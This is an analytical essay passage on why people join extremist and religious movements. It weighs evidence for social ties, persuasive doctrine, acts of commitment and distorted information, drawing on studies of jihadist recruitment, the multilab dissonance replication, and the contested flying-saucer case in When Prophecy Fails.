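Friendship drew people to the church, but Barker thinks its religious teaching also drew a considerable number of converts and may have played a significant part for most of them. The political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz found that some recruits to political Islam in Britain also weighed arguments before they committed themselves. Galanter's results are compatible with this. The people who stayed after the first two days both felt warmer towards the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left, and the comparison cannot show which came first.

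### Friends and relatives among jihadists

Terrorist groups are harder to observe than workshops, so researchers have mostly reconstructed recruitment from biographies. Of the jihadists in Marc Sageman's *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), 68 percent already had friends in the movement or joined with a group of friends. Another 20 percent had close relatives in it. Many joined while living abroad, away from their families and old friends. A lonely student who went to a mosque for company might meet a few other expatriates there, and the whole circle could become more militant over months of shared meals and talk.

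The groups of friends who joined together do not quite fit Lofland and Stark's model, because they may have included no converts at the start. Friends can move towards an extreme view together, each encouraged by the others. Sageman's percentages do not separate these cases from those in which an existing member drew in a newcomer.

Sean Reynolds and Mohammed Hafez examined 99 Germans who had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq, in *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (2019). They compared three explanations: personal ties, poor integration into German society, and radicalization through social media. They found modest support for poor integration and almost none for social media. The fighters tended to come in clusters from the same local scenes, and groups of friends often left together. The contrast between personal ties and social media may come partly from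 the evidence available, because court records and news reports usually show whom a man travelled with but are less likely to show what he had watched alone.

People who attack alone can still have social ties, so they are not a clear exception to this view. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks in Europe and the United States. In about 64 percent of the cases, the person had told family or friends what he intended to do. These confidants did not necessarily inspire the plan, though, and some may have been appalled by it. In the American database described earlier, extremists without radical friends were not clearly less violent, which also counts somewhat against the theory.

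Online contact blurs the distinction further. Lofland and Stark assumed that intensive interaction, their seventh condition, required physical closeness, because in 1965 nothing else allowed hourly contact. A chat group whose members answer at any time of day could meet that condition better than a weekly prayer meeting does. If so, a young man whose family considers him isolated may have plenty of friends, and a researcher who counted only the people he met in person would wrongly record him as having radicalized without any.

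### Whether ties explain anything without a comparison group

Nearly everyone has friends, so Sageman's 68 percent needs a comparison group, and the conclusion depends on which group is used. Suppose a city has 100,000 young men, of whom 1,000 have a friend in a militant group and 100 join it. If 68 of the recruits come from those 1,000, a man with such a friend has about a 7 percent chance of joining, compared with about 3 in 10,000 for a man without one. Across the whole city, the tie strongly predicts who joins. But 932 of the 1,000 men with a militant friend do not join, and the tie cannot explain why they differ from the 68 who do.

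Influence may not explain even the large difference between people who have a tie to a member and people who don't. Militants make friends with people who already think as they do. Secret organizations also prefer recruits a member can vouch for, because a stranger may be an informer. When a group chooses recruits this way, a friendship explains why it accepted someone more than why that person wanted to join.

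Few early studies of conversion compared converts with anyone else. Max Heirich's *Change of Heart* (1977) compared Catholic Pentecostals with a matched sample of Catholics who had not joined the movement. Many converts described great stress before their conversion, but Greil and Rudy report that this did not distinguish them significantly from the other Catholics. Religious upbringing did not account for conversion either. In Heirich's analysis, friends and other trusted people mainly influenced those who were already on a religious quest. This suggests that social ties help explain where a religious search ends more than why it begins.

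Heirich's finding about stress has not held in every comparison. Ullman (1979), in *Change of Mind or Heart?*, found that converts described a more traumatic childhood and a more stressful adolescence than non-converts, and more often reported an absent father or conflict with their father. But like the Nichiren Shoshu members, her converts were looking back after they had changed. Galanter partly avoided this problem by testing people during the workshops. Greil and Rudy note that his participants scored lower on well-being than a matched group of outsiders, which is some evidence that they really were unhappy beforehand.

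His workshops also provide the best available answer to the objection about friends. Everyone there had met the same kind of members and heard the same lectures, but among those who stayed past the first weekend, those who joined had weaker ties elsewhere. Joining seems to depend on how a person's attachments inside the group compare with those outside it. This claim is more precise than saying that recruits have friends, and it could have turned out to be false. The evidence still comes from one movement and from people who had chosen to attend.

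### How a bond changes what counts as a good reason

Snow and Phillips suggest that a bond carries information to someone who would otherwise never hear it, makes the message more credible, and puts pressure on him to consider it. Trusting the message more because of the bond is often rational. If a sensible and honest friend believes something surprising, her belief is some evidence for it, and better evidence than a stranger's.

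Trust of this kind goes wrong when people count the same evidence several times. Suppose a man puts the odds that a doctrine is true at 1 to 1,000 and multiplies them by ten for each friend who believes it. Five friends who had reached the belief independently would bring him to 100 to 1 in favour. If all five learned it from one missionary and added nothing of their own, their agreement counts as one testimony and should bring him only to 1 to 100. Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer all traced their belief back to Miss Lee, so their agreement added little to her testimony.

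A bond also affects whom a person consults about his doubts. Lester, a graduate student in linguistics and the most intellectual of the early converts, still had objections weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee. He told an observer that she kept answering his questions and that he was beginning to close the holes he had found in her doctrine. He was reasoning, and his objections may have been good ones, but he was taking them to the person whose approval he most wanted, and he treated any she could not yet answer as a gap in his own understanding. If he had taken them to a sceptical friend, each unanswered objection would have counted against the doctrine.

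People can also easily mistake the happiness of being among new friends for evidence that the group's beliefs are true. When Miss Lee first met Moon's followers in Korea, she could not agree with his message intellectually. But she had just recovered from a long illness and felt alive in their company, and she took this as her spirit's testimony. She lived in Moon's house, enjoyed being near him, and eventually decided that the message was true. Her happiness was good evidence that the group was kind to her, but it was not evidence for the group's belief that the world would end in 1967.

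Once the new friends matter more than the old ones, criticism from outside can strengthen the belief. A newly converted soldier wrote to his family about the movement, and his mother wrote back and called him a fanatic. Her letter hurt him more than anything he had ever experienced. Then he remembered that others in the group had suffered the same rejection, as Jesus had. He decided that he was beginning to understand what they had gone through, and he took his mother's warning as a sign that he was on the right path.

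Attachment to someone outside a group can also weaken belief. A newly married student was drawn to the doctrine as he grew close to Lester and Miss Lee, while his wife tried to accept it and could not. One evening, just before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He stopped believing it months later, when he was back with his wife and away from the believers.

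## The view that the ideas themselves persuade

In *Radical Islam Rising* (2005), Quintan Wiktorowicz argues that members of al-Muhajiroun, a London-based Islamist group, made sacrifices for it because of what they had come to believe. Christine Fair of the United States Institute of Peace, reviewing the book, reports that members gave the group a third of their salaries and that many took worse-paid jobs to keep time free for its activities. Some were sacked for belonging to it, many went to jail or paid fines, and other Muslims derided them as a lunatic fringe. Friendship can explain why someone starts going to meetings, but most people can find company without giving up so much.

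### From a crisis to a costly duty

Al-Muhajiroun wanted military coups to establish Islamic states wherever Muslims lived, including Britain. It had 160 formal members, and about 700 other people took lessons from its leader, the preacher Omar Bakri Mohammad, and his instructors. In the second half of 2002, Wiktorowicz interviewed activists, attended lessons and demonstrations, and read hundreds of the group's documents.

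In his account, recruitment begins with what he calls a cognitive opening, an experience that shakes a person's confidence in his existing beliefs. It might be racial discrimination, money trouble or a death in the family. The group also tried to create such openings. Middle East Quarterly describes an imagined conversation between Bakri and someone from Bangladesh about food prices, the shortage of doctors and the backlogged courts. Bakri presents them all as one failure of management that his religious ideology would fix.

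The person then looks for a teacher. Islam has no central body that certifies scholars, so he has to judge for himself who is qualified. Activists told Wiktorowicz that they wanted someone who would speak about Kashmir, the September 11 attacks and how to live as a Muslim in Britain. They found Bakri learned and fearless, though most British Muslims dismissed him as a clown.

A student who trusted Bakri could still attend the lessons and leave the dangerous work to others, unless he accepted what the lessons taught. According to the extracts from the book in Vridar's *does growing dewy eyed at the mere mention of paradise lead to* (2016), students learned that their main interest was their own salvation, which required *tawhid*, belief in the oneness of God. The group interpreted this to mean that only God may make law, so anyone who votes for a legislator gives a human being a power that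 belongs to God and will suffer in hell for eternity unless he repents. Students also learned that salvation required risky activism, and that nobody could be saved by someone else's. A student who accepted all this would have to take part himself, and would see prison as minor compared with eternity in hell.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises depend on Bakri's authority. Most Muslims reject his reading of the texts, and a student who doubted it had no reason to accept the duties.

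### The convert as an active seeker

Wiktorowicz's recruits had questions, looked for answers and compared what different people offered, unlike the brainwashed victims whom worried parents imagined in the 1970s. Lofland and Stark had also made such searching a condition of conversion, but in Wiktorowicz's account it ends with a teacher and an argument rather than in friendship, as it did in their model.

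A recruit named Islam had grown up in a Bangladeshi family without practising its religion. One Ramadan his uncle dragged him to the mosque, where a clever boy of about fifteen sat down beside him day after day and compared democracy, Marxism and other ideologies. "It stimulated my brain, and I started asking questions," he told Wiktorowicz. The boy was an activist who hid his membership so that Islam would reach his own conclusions. Islam did think for himself, but about alternatives someone else had chosen. Godfrey (2016) quotes this story in *How Minds Are Opened to Extremist Views* and recognizes the method from the Worldwide Church of God, to which he once belonged. Its preachers told people not to believe them but to prove it for themselves, and then supplied the reading.

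Most of the activists had not been religious before, so they would have struggled to tell a great scholar from a confident one. To find out how they differed from other Muslims, Wiktorowicz commissioned a survey of Muslims in London. He received 73 replies to 350 paper forms and another 31 online. Most respondents had also had an experience that made them re-examine their faith, often a death in the family, but they already had a firm grounding in it. Wiktorowicz thinks this grounding helps explain why they did not join.

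However, nothing in the survey indicated that any of them had ever dealt with an al-Muhajiroun activist, so it is unclear whether they could resist the argument or had never heard it. They also had no apparent social ties to the group, while such ties were common among the activists, so a defender of the bonds-first view could also cite the survey.

Wiktorowicz met the activists only after they had joined, and with Bakri's permission. By then they had already taken lessons on why a Muslim should be an activist. His interviews with people who had left are therefore useful, but they provide mixed evidence. Some left because they no longer believed in Bakri's authority, as one would expect if belief had kept them in. Others left when the legal and social risks grew after September 11. If they had thought their salvation was at stake, a greater risk of prison should have made little difference.

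### Whether money can buy off a sacred value

If people profess a principle to hide a material interest, a good enough offer should weaken their attachment to it. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers counted the issue as a sacred value for those who also held that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. This group made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

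Each participant responded to hypothetical peace deals. A random third read a deal that required a painful concession. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Sample | Concession required | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes |
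| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognize the refugees' right of return, but admit none | A life free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish right to the land |
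| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognize the Jewish right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | A life free of Israeli violence | Israel recognizes the right of return symbolically |

When the deal included a benefit, participants without a sacred value were less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, while those with a sacred value were angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions worked better on participants with a sacred value. Among the refugees in this group, such a concession roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack, without making them noticeably more confident that the deal would succeed.

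Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The main results for added benefits would still be significant in a two-tailed test, since doubling the largest p-value for violence gives 0.013. According to Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence*, a study of young Israeli Jews, concludes that support for violence has more to do with meaning and justice than with practical benefit.

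These results are strong evidence against the idea that such principles are only a cover for material interests, but weaker evidence that doctrine persuaded anyone. The researchers could randomly assign the deals but not the sacred values, and a refugee may hold the right of return sacred because his parents did. He may also refuse the money out of loyalty to the people around him. Loyalty and commitment to a sacred value are hard to separate in Atran's (2025) *What Sustains Wars*, because his "devoted actors" are bound to their comrades by the ideals they hold sacred.

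### Katsafanas on what makes a fanatic

Many people with sacred values live peacefully among people who reject those values, so a sacred value does not by itself make someone a fanatic. Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant attributed fanaticism to a failure of reason. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) summarizes their shared view that the fanatic is unwavering about an ideal, refuses to expose it to rational criticism, and claims support for it from beyond reason, such as from a revelation.

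Katsafanas objects that this describes too many people. Pope Francis was committed to his faith all his life and called its revealed truths non-negotiable, yet he preached tolerance and condemned violence. If someone doubts that Francis refused to question his beliefs, the objection also works with an imaginary believer who does refuse and is just as peaceful. Katsafanas calls such people true believers. They may have a defect of reason, but it has no direct connection with intolerance.

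He proposes that a fanatic meets four conditions:

- He holds a sacred value, which he will not compromise, question or weigh against other things.
- He needs to treat it as sacred in order to hold himself together. Without it, he would not know who he was.
- He thinks the value itself loses standing when others reject it. The Amish keep their own way of life without needing outsiders to endorse it, but a fanatic experiences dissent as damage.
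- He identifies with a group defined by the value, so he sees outsiders as a threat to the value, the group and himself.

A fanatic may reason well about everything outside his fanatical belief. Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer of the 1870s, killed his daughter because he believed God had asked him for a sacrifice, and he expected her to rise on the third day. When she did not, he calmly said that a "day" in scripture can be any length.

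This account only partly supports the view that ideas persuade. If the second condition is right, the fanatic needs some absolute commitment more than he needs this particular one. Katsafanas cites Devon Arthurs, whose need for a violent creed stayed the same when he replaced one with another. Arthurs was an American neo-Nazi who converted to Islam and then killed his two neo-Nazi roommates.

But a person can also become violent because his creed requires it. Katsafanas mentions this possibility but sets it aside as contingent and philosophically uninteresting, because he is looking for a connection within the fanatic's own psychology. Anyone who wants to explain actual extremists has to consider it. A student who sincerely accepted al-Muhajiroun's lessons had a reason to take risks for the cause, even if his sense of himself was secure.

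### Whether ideology causes or justifies

The jihadists Marc Sageman studied mostly joined through friends and relatives, which some researchers take as a sign that ideology only supplies the justification. Lorne Dawson, a sociologist of religion, objects to treating religious reasons as a cover for other motives. He and Amarnath Amarasingam interviewed twenty foreign fighters in Syria and Iraq, who explained themselves largely in moral and religious terms and said little about poor prospects at home. In *Extremism* (2021), the philosopher Quassim Cassam distinguishes extreme ideologies from extreme methods and an extremist frame of mind. On his account, people can be extremists because of what they believe, regardless of whom they associate with. Ideology also gives a grievance its target, as narratives do in significance quest theory.

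Defenders of the bonds-first view reply that fighters learn such reasons from the group, as the Hofstadgroup member who stayed for the company did. They are right about joining, but a reason learned late can still affect what someone does next. Medical students learn from their teachers why they should wash their hands, and later wash them for that reason. A better test is whether the same group of friends would have acted differently under a different doctrine. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Religious Extremism* allows for groups with extreme politics whose shared theology rules out violence. If researchers compared such groups with violent ones that had recruited in the same way, a difference in conduct would be hard to attribute to friendship. On present evidence, ties are probably the better explanation for who joins, and ideas for whom members attack and what they are prepared to suffer.

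### What would show which came first

Interviews with people before they join would help most in determining whether ideas or bonds come first. If ideas come first, some people should be convinced before they have friends in the group and then seek it out. If bonds come first, people should grow close to members while they still find the doctrine strange. Lofland and Stark observed some people who were still deciding and reported the second pattern, but Galanter's workshop tests did not establish which came first. There is very little evidence of this kind on violent groups, since researchers usually learn a recruit's name only after he has joined or been arrested.

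A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly over several years, would avoid relying on memory, but a random panel would have to be very large to include enough recruits. Britain had about 1.6 million Muslims in 2001 and al-Muhajiroun had 160 members, so a random panel of 10,000 British Muslims would have contained about one member. Researchers would do better to start with people already on the edge of a group, such as the roughly 700 al-Muhajiroun students who were not formal members. Asking them every few months what they believed and who their friends were might have shown whether beliefs or friendships changed first in those who later joined, and how they differed from those who heard the same lessons but didn't join.

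## The view that acts of commitment come first and belief follows

A panel study that recorded only beliefs and friendships would miss how much each person had done for the movement. Suppose a student goes to a demonstration because a friend asked him to. A colleague sees him there and asks why he went. He does not want to admit that he was being polite, so he gives the best reasons he can think of, and afterwards they seem like his own. When the organizers ask him to speak at the next demonstration, he now has a reason to agree. A convert of this kind reasons about each act after he has done it. He comes to believe his justification, and that belief makes a larger act seem reasonable.

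The American psychologist Leon Festinger attributed the change of belief to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. He thought this discomfort pushes people to resolve the inconsistency, and since they can't undo an act, they usually change the belief. In 1959 he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but the students paid $1 needed another justification, so they decided that the tasks had been fairly interesting.

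Later experimenters mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. A volunteer cannot excuse an act by saying he was ordered to do it, so he should change his mind more than someone who was. If that is right, a movement that lets recruits volunteer will end up with firmer believers than one that gives orders.

### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction on a much larger scale than any earlier study. They adapted a 1983 experiment that had ten students in each group and found a very large effect of choice, 2.4 standard deviations. For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students.

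In nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. Some had to write arguments for it. Others got the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that it was voluntary and had them sign a form. A control group, which also got the reminder, suggested other topics for a university committee to look into. Everyone then rated their support for the rise from 1 to 9. Most had answered the same question in a survey at least a week earlier.

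| Task | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, with a reminder of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, as instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, with a reminder of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The difference between the first two groups was -0.03 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval -0.10 to 0.04), so any effect in the predicted direction was probably tiny. But students who argued for the rise by choice ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than the control group, although they were still firmly opposed, with an average of 2.6 out of 9.

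In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers counts this last result as support for the core of the theory. Students who argued for the rise did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group, as the theory predicts. But among those who argued for it by choice, the ones who felt worse ended up less favourable to it, and the discomfort did not account for the shift. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the students persuaded themselves. The students had spent up to five minutes looking for arguments on one side and had presumably found some. The control group had not contradicted itself or looked for such arguments, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

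Defenders of the theory found other faults. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who simply received instructions still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) replies that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in the same condition and were still interpreted as support for the theory. Another commentary reanalysed the data and found that the freer students felt when they argued for the rise, the more their attitudes shifted. This is only a correlation, though, and someone who strongly opposes a fee rise may both feel pushed into writing the essay and refuse to change their mind.

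The objection about freedom is reasonable, and one experiment cannot refute the whole theory. But the older evidence is too weak to outweigh the new result. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies that used this kind of essay and found an average of about 17 people per condition. A simple comparison needs about 86 people per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of ordinary size in social psychology. The largest of the earlier studies had 70.

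### Putting more into a failing course

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). In the experiment, 240 business students each played the financial vice-president of a company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others read that someone else had made the choice. All of them then learned how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

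Students whose own choice of division had gone badly gave that division an average of $13.1 million, while those who had inherited the bad choice gave it $9.4 million. Both groups were funding a struggling division, so any sensible reason to invest more in one would apply to both. If the students had simply preferred the division they had picked, they should have favoured it about as much when it did well. But the gap between chosen and inherited divisions was only $0.8 million after success, compared with $3.6 million after failure.

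*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the research that followed. Responsibility for the first decision made people more likely to continue, as did the amount already spent and various features of the project and its setting. The wish to justify oneself is therefore one cause among several.

These experiments measured what people invested, and people can invest more without believing more. A militant may carry on despite private doubts because stopping would mean admitting that he had hurt people for nothing. Escalation could therefore keep him in a movement even if dissonance did not change his beliefs.

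### The flying-saucer group as Festinger told it

The most famous evidence that commitment strengthens belief comes from outside the laboratory. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages through her handwriting. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting the prophecy too aggressively.

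Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes what happened. On December 20 the believers gathered at Martin's house. They had practised a password and removed the metal from their clothes, but no saucer came. Early the next morning Martin received a message, later known as the Christmas message, saying that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned them with the news, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols and waited again for the saucers.

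The three psychologists concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and have fellow believers around them, will keep it even when events prove it wrong. They will also try harder to win converts, because each new believer makes the belief seem more likely to be true. The psychologists suggested that early Christianity might have spread for the same reason after the crucifixion.

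### What the researchers' notes show

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's own papers, some of them only recently unsealed, to give a very different account from the book's. The argument of *When Prophecy Fails* requires that recruiting was minimal before the prophecy failed, and it was not. In the spring of 1954 Martin was already writing down instructions from aliens to spread the news. A flying-saucer magazine published Laughead's announcement of the flood in September and a sequel in October, although the book reported that nobody seemed to have printed the announcement. Martin also clashed with the local police over her work with high-school students.

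Riecken also played an active role in the group, which called him Brother Henry. At one meeting in November, everyone sat meditating until he arrived, and Martin then asked him for a message. He wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he'd had one to give.

On the night itself, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why no saucer had come, then walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead's reply seems to sum up the whole theory. He said that he had given up nearly everything and left himself no way back, and that "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced ecstatically that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened at once and started writing the Christmas message.

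The group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting and thought nobody was leading. In 1955 Martin told a magazine she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages for the rest of her life and attracted new followers, who compiled her teachings in 24 volumes. According to Kelly, none of the volumes contains a defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message.

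### How much of Kelly's case holds up

The evidence on early recruiting is strong. A defender of the book could discount some of it, such as Riecken's December 18 note about "a great deal of proselytizing", because the saucers had already missed an appointment by then, but that objection does not apply to the messages from the spring or the magazine letters from the autumn.

Riecken's part in the events of that night is also well documented, in his own notes and Festinger's. Because of it, the case cannot test how believers respond when left to themselves. Laughead's speech still has some value as evidence, because Riecken's plea explains why Laughead spoke at that moment better than it explains why he gave those particular reasons. Laughead really had lost his job. But he was comforting a friend he revered, so he likely sounded surer than he was.

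Kelly is less convincing when he says that belief simply died. He grants that members acted as if they believed for several days, and he found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. They and Martin went on studying messages from aliens together in Latin America. Kelly replies, fairly, that the book was about one prophecy and its reinterpretation, so a general belief in aliens does not count. But one of his examples of backtracking is Laughead's remark that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a way to say the prophecy had come true than like giving it up.

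He also claims that the three psychologists knew their central claims were false. The notes do show that they concealed things. The book describes a believer who would not open a box of Martin's papers for fear of breaking its magic seal. According to the notes, Riecken put the seal on himself and gave the box to one of the paid observers. But Riecken took Laughead's speech as confirmation of the theory, which suggests that he believed the conclusion while misreporting the evidence for it.

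### Whether groups survive a failed prophecy

Even if the Martin group collapsed, other groups might survive a failed prophecy. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that a prophecy is only one part of a believer's worldview, so the worldview can survive the prophecy's failure. Members usually decide that the event took place invisibly. The Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups, expected a revelation involving nuclear energy by Christmas morning 1967. When nothing visible happened, one American member said that people had taken the words too literally, and a year later she reported a great outpouring of cosmic energy. Melton found no noticeable increase in recruiting.

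His other main example is the English prophet Joanna Southcott, who announced in 1814, at 64, that she would bear a holy child. She showed signs of pregnancy, which then disappeared, and she died within weeks. A follower named George Turner explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven, a claim nobody could check, and most of the movement stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and when it did not, he lost his credibility.

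In a 1999 review, the sociologist Lorne Dawson also concluded that many groups survive. In a separate 2025 article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly objects that such reviews suffer from survivorship bias, because a group that still exists is much easier to study than one that has vanished. Suppose that 100 groups make a failed prediction and 80 of them dissolve. If historians find 18 of the 20 survivors but only 4 of the 80 that dissolved, they will put the survival rate at 82 percent (18 of 22) when it is 20 percent.

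Kelly also disputes the cases themselves. He says that of five groups Melton cited as survivors, two broke up immediately, one lost many members, and the fate of another cannot be checked. Both reviewers had counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson had also included a Canadian group that, according to his own source, was already defunct.

The bias is real, but measuring the true survival rate would require a list of groups drawn up before their prophecies failed. Some groups do survive, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have outlasted several failed dates, although studies found that their recruiting suffered. Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Kelly lists this as a case in which conviction did not last, but Hardyck and Braden described people who came out with their faith intact and did not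 try to convert anyone. So belief can survive a failed prophecy, but the evidence that failure makes believers recruit harder is very poor.

A group can also look more convinced after a failure without any member becoming more convinced. One of Martin's newer followers went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first missed pickup and never came back. When less convinced members leave, the group's average conviction goes up.

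### Costly demands as a screen

The economist Laurence Iannaccone bases his theory of strict groups on this kind of selection in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) and *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). He starts from the fact that members produce much of what a religious group offers, such as warm company, lively worship and help in a crisis, so half-hearted members can benefit from the others' effort while contributing little. A strange diet, a dress code or a ban on outside entertainment drives many half-hearted members away. It also makes outside activities less attractive to those who remain, so they put more into the group.

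Suppose a congregation has 50 devoted members who each give ten hours a week and 50 half-hearted ones who each give two, for an average of six. Suppose also that each hour of that average makes membership worth $10 a week to every member, so membership is worth $60 a week to each. The leaders then introduce a conspicuous dress code. The embarrassment costs a devoted member the equivalent of $20 a week, because most of his friends belong to the group, but it costs a half-hearted member $120, because he has to wear the clothes around friends and colleagues outside the group.

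The half-hearted members leave, since even a congregation of devoted people would be worth only $100 to them. Average effort rises to ten hours, and each devoted member now gets $100 of benefit for $20 of embarrassment. He is $20 better off than before, even though the rule looks like pure sacrifice.

Nobody in this example changed his mind. An outsider who compared the congregation with a less demanding one would find that its members sacrificed more and were more devoted, and might wrongly conclude that the sacrifice had caused the devotion. An observer could make the same mistake about al-Muhajiroun, whose members gave up a third of their salaries. Their sacrifices may have deepened their belief, or the demand for sacrifice may have kept out everyone whose belief was shallow.

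Studies of people who did not choose their hardship can help tell these explanations apart. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint that followed the replication, reviews studies of military conscription and reports that forced service did not produce the attitudes that would justify it. That counts against the idea that any hardship makes people value its purpose. It is a weaker objection to Festinger, who would have said that being forced gave conscripts an excuse for serving. The preprint's evidence on college fraternities is more relevant to his view, because students choose to join them. Studies that followed members over time found that hazing did not predict greater solidarity.

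### What remains of the commitment view

The best-supported step in the sequence that began with the demonstration is that the student comes to favour a cause somewhat more by arguing for it. This can happen even if he does not feel that he chose to argue, so a movement that orders new members to hand out leaflets and answer questions in the street may influence them as much as one that waits for volunteers. The experiment measured opinions immediately after one short essay, and nobody knows whether months of arguing would add up to a conversion or whether each small shift would fade.

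If self-persuasion explains the shift, the student's mistake was looking for reasons on only one side, though the reasons he found may be good ones. Spending an hour on the case against the cause might well have moved him back, but a movement has little reason to ask him to do that.

The evidence that sacrifice itself creates belief is much weaker, but sacrifice can still keep someone in a group, sometimes for sensible reasons. Staw's students could have switched divisions without losing anything themselves, but a man who has lost his job and his old friends for a cause has less to go back to, so staying may be his best option even if he is no longer sure the cause is right. This is also a reason to put off irreversible steps while still undecided, as advocates of a long reflection propose. Laughead told Riecken that he had cut every bridge, and within weeks he had also sold his house in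 Michigan.

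## The view that extremists reason normally from distorted evidence

The students who wrote essays in favour of higher fees looked for reasons on one side because an experimenter asked them to. Other people hear only one side for years because of where they were born or who they know. They may weigh what they hear as carefully as anyone and still reach extreme beliefs. If so, the fault lies in their evidence, and a more careful thinker with the same evidence might have believed much the same.

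### Why it can be reasonable to believe your own group

In *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism*, Hardin (2002) bases his argument on the fact that people learn nearly everything from others. Few of us have checked for ourselves that antibiotics work or that the Battle of Waterloo took place. Checking takes time and often training. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hardin argues that what people know depends partly on how hard it is for them to acquire, keep or revise a belief. Accepting what everyone around you agrees on takes little effort and usually works, because neighbours tend to be right about most practical matters.

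The same policy misleads someone whose neighbours all belong to one sect or militant cell. Everyone he trusts tells him that an enemy is planning to destroy his people. Hardin called this a crippled epistemology, meaning that the person knows very little and nearly all of it comes from his own group. "Crippled" describes the information he has, and his reasoning may be quite ordinary. According to a summary in Bend Bulletin's *Politics’ ‘crippled epistemology’* (2012), Hardin thought that many extremists, including terrorists, were not stupid, insane or badly educated.

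Hardin opens with Jeremy Bentham's remark that fanaticism is never stopped by conscience, because "it has pressed conscience into service". One would expect this of a decent person with bad information. If he sincerely believes that his people face destruction, he will feel bound by conscience to fight.

The argument fits followers better than leaders. *Rational Fundamentalism*, which builds a model on Hardin's theory, covers only ordinary members who accept what their authorities tell them. The paper treats the model as an ideal type, so researchers have to check in each case whether its conditions hold, and in many cases they don't. Al-Muhajiroun's members lived in London, where other Muslims told them they were a lunatic fringe. They had heard the other side, so a shortage of information cannot explain why it made so little impression on them.

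### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which most writers treat as the same thing. He defines an epistemic bubble as an information environment from which relevant voices are missing. A bubble can form by accident, because people choose friends they like and then get their news from those friends, who mostly share their politics. In Nguyen's example, someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might hear about every new opera in New York but miss his country's slide into fascism.

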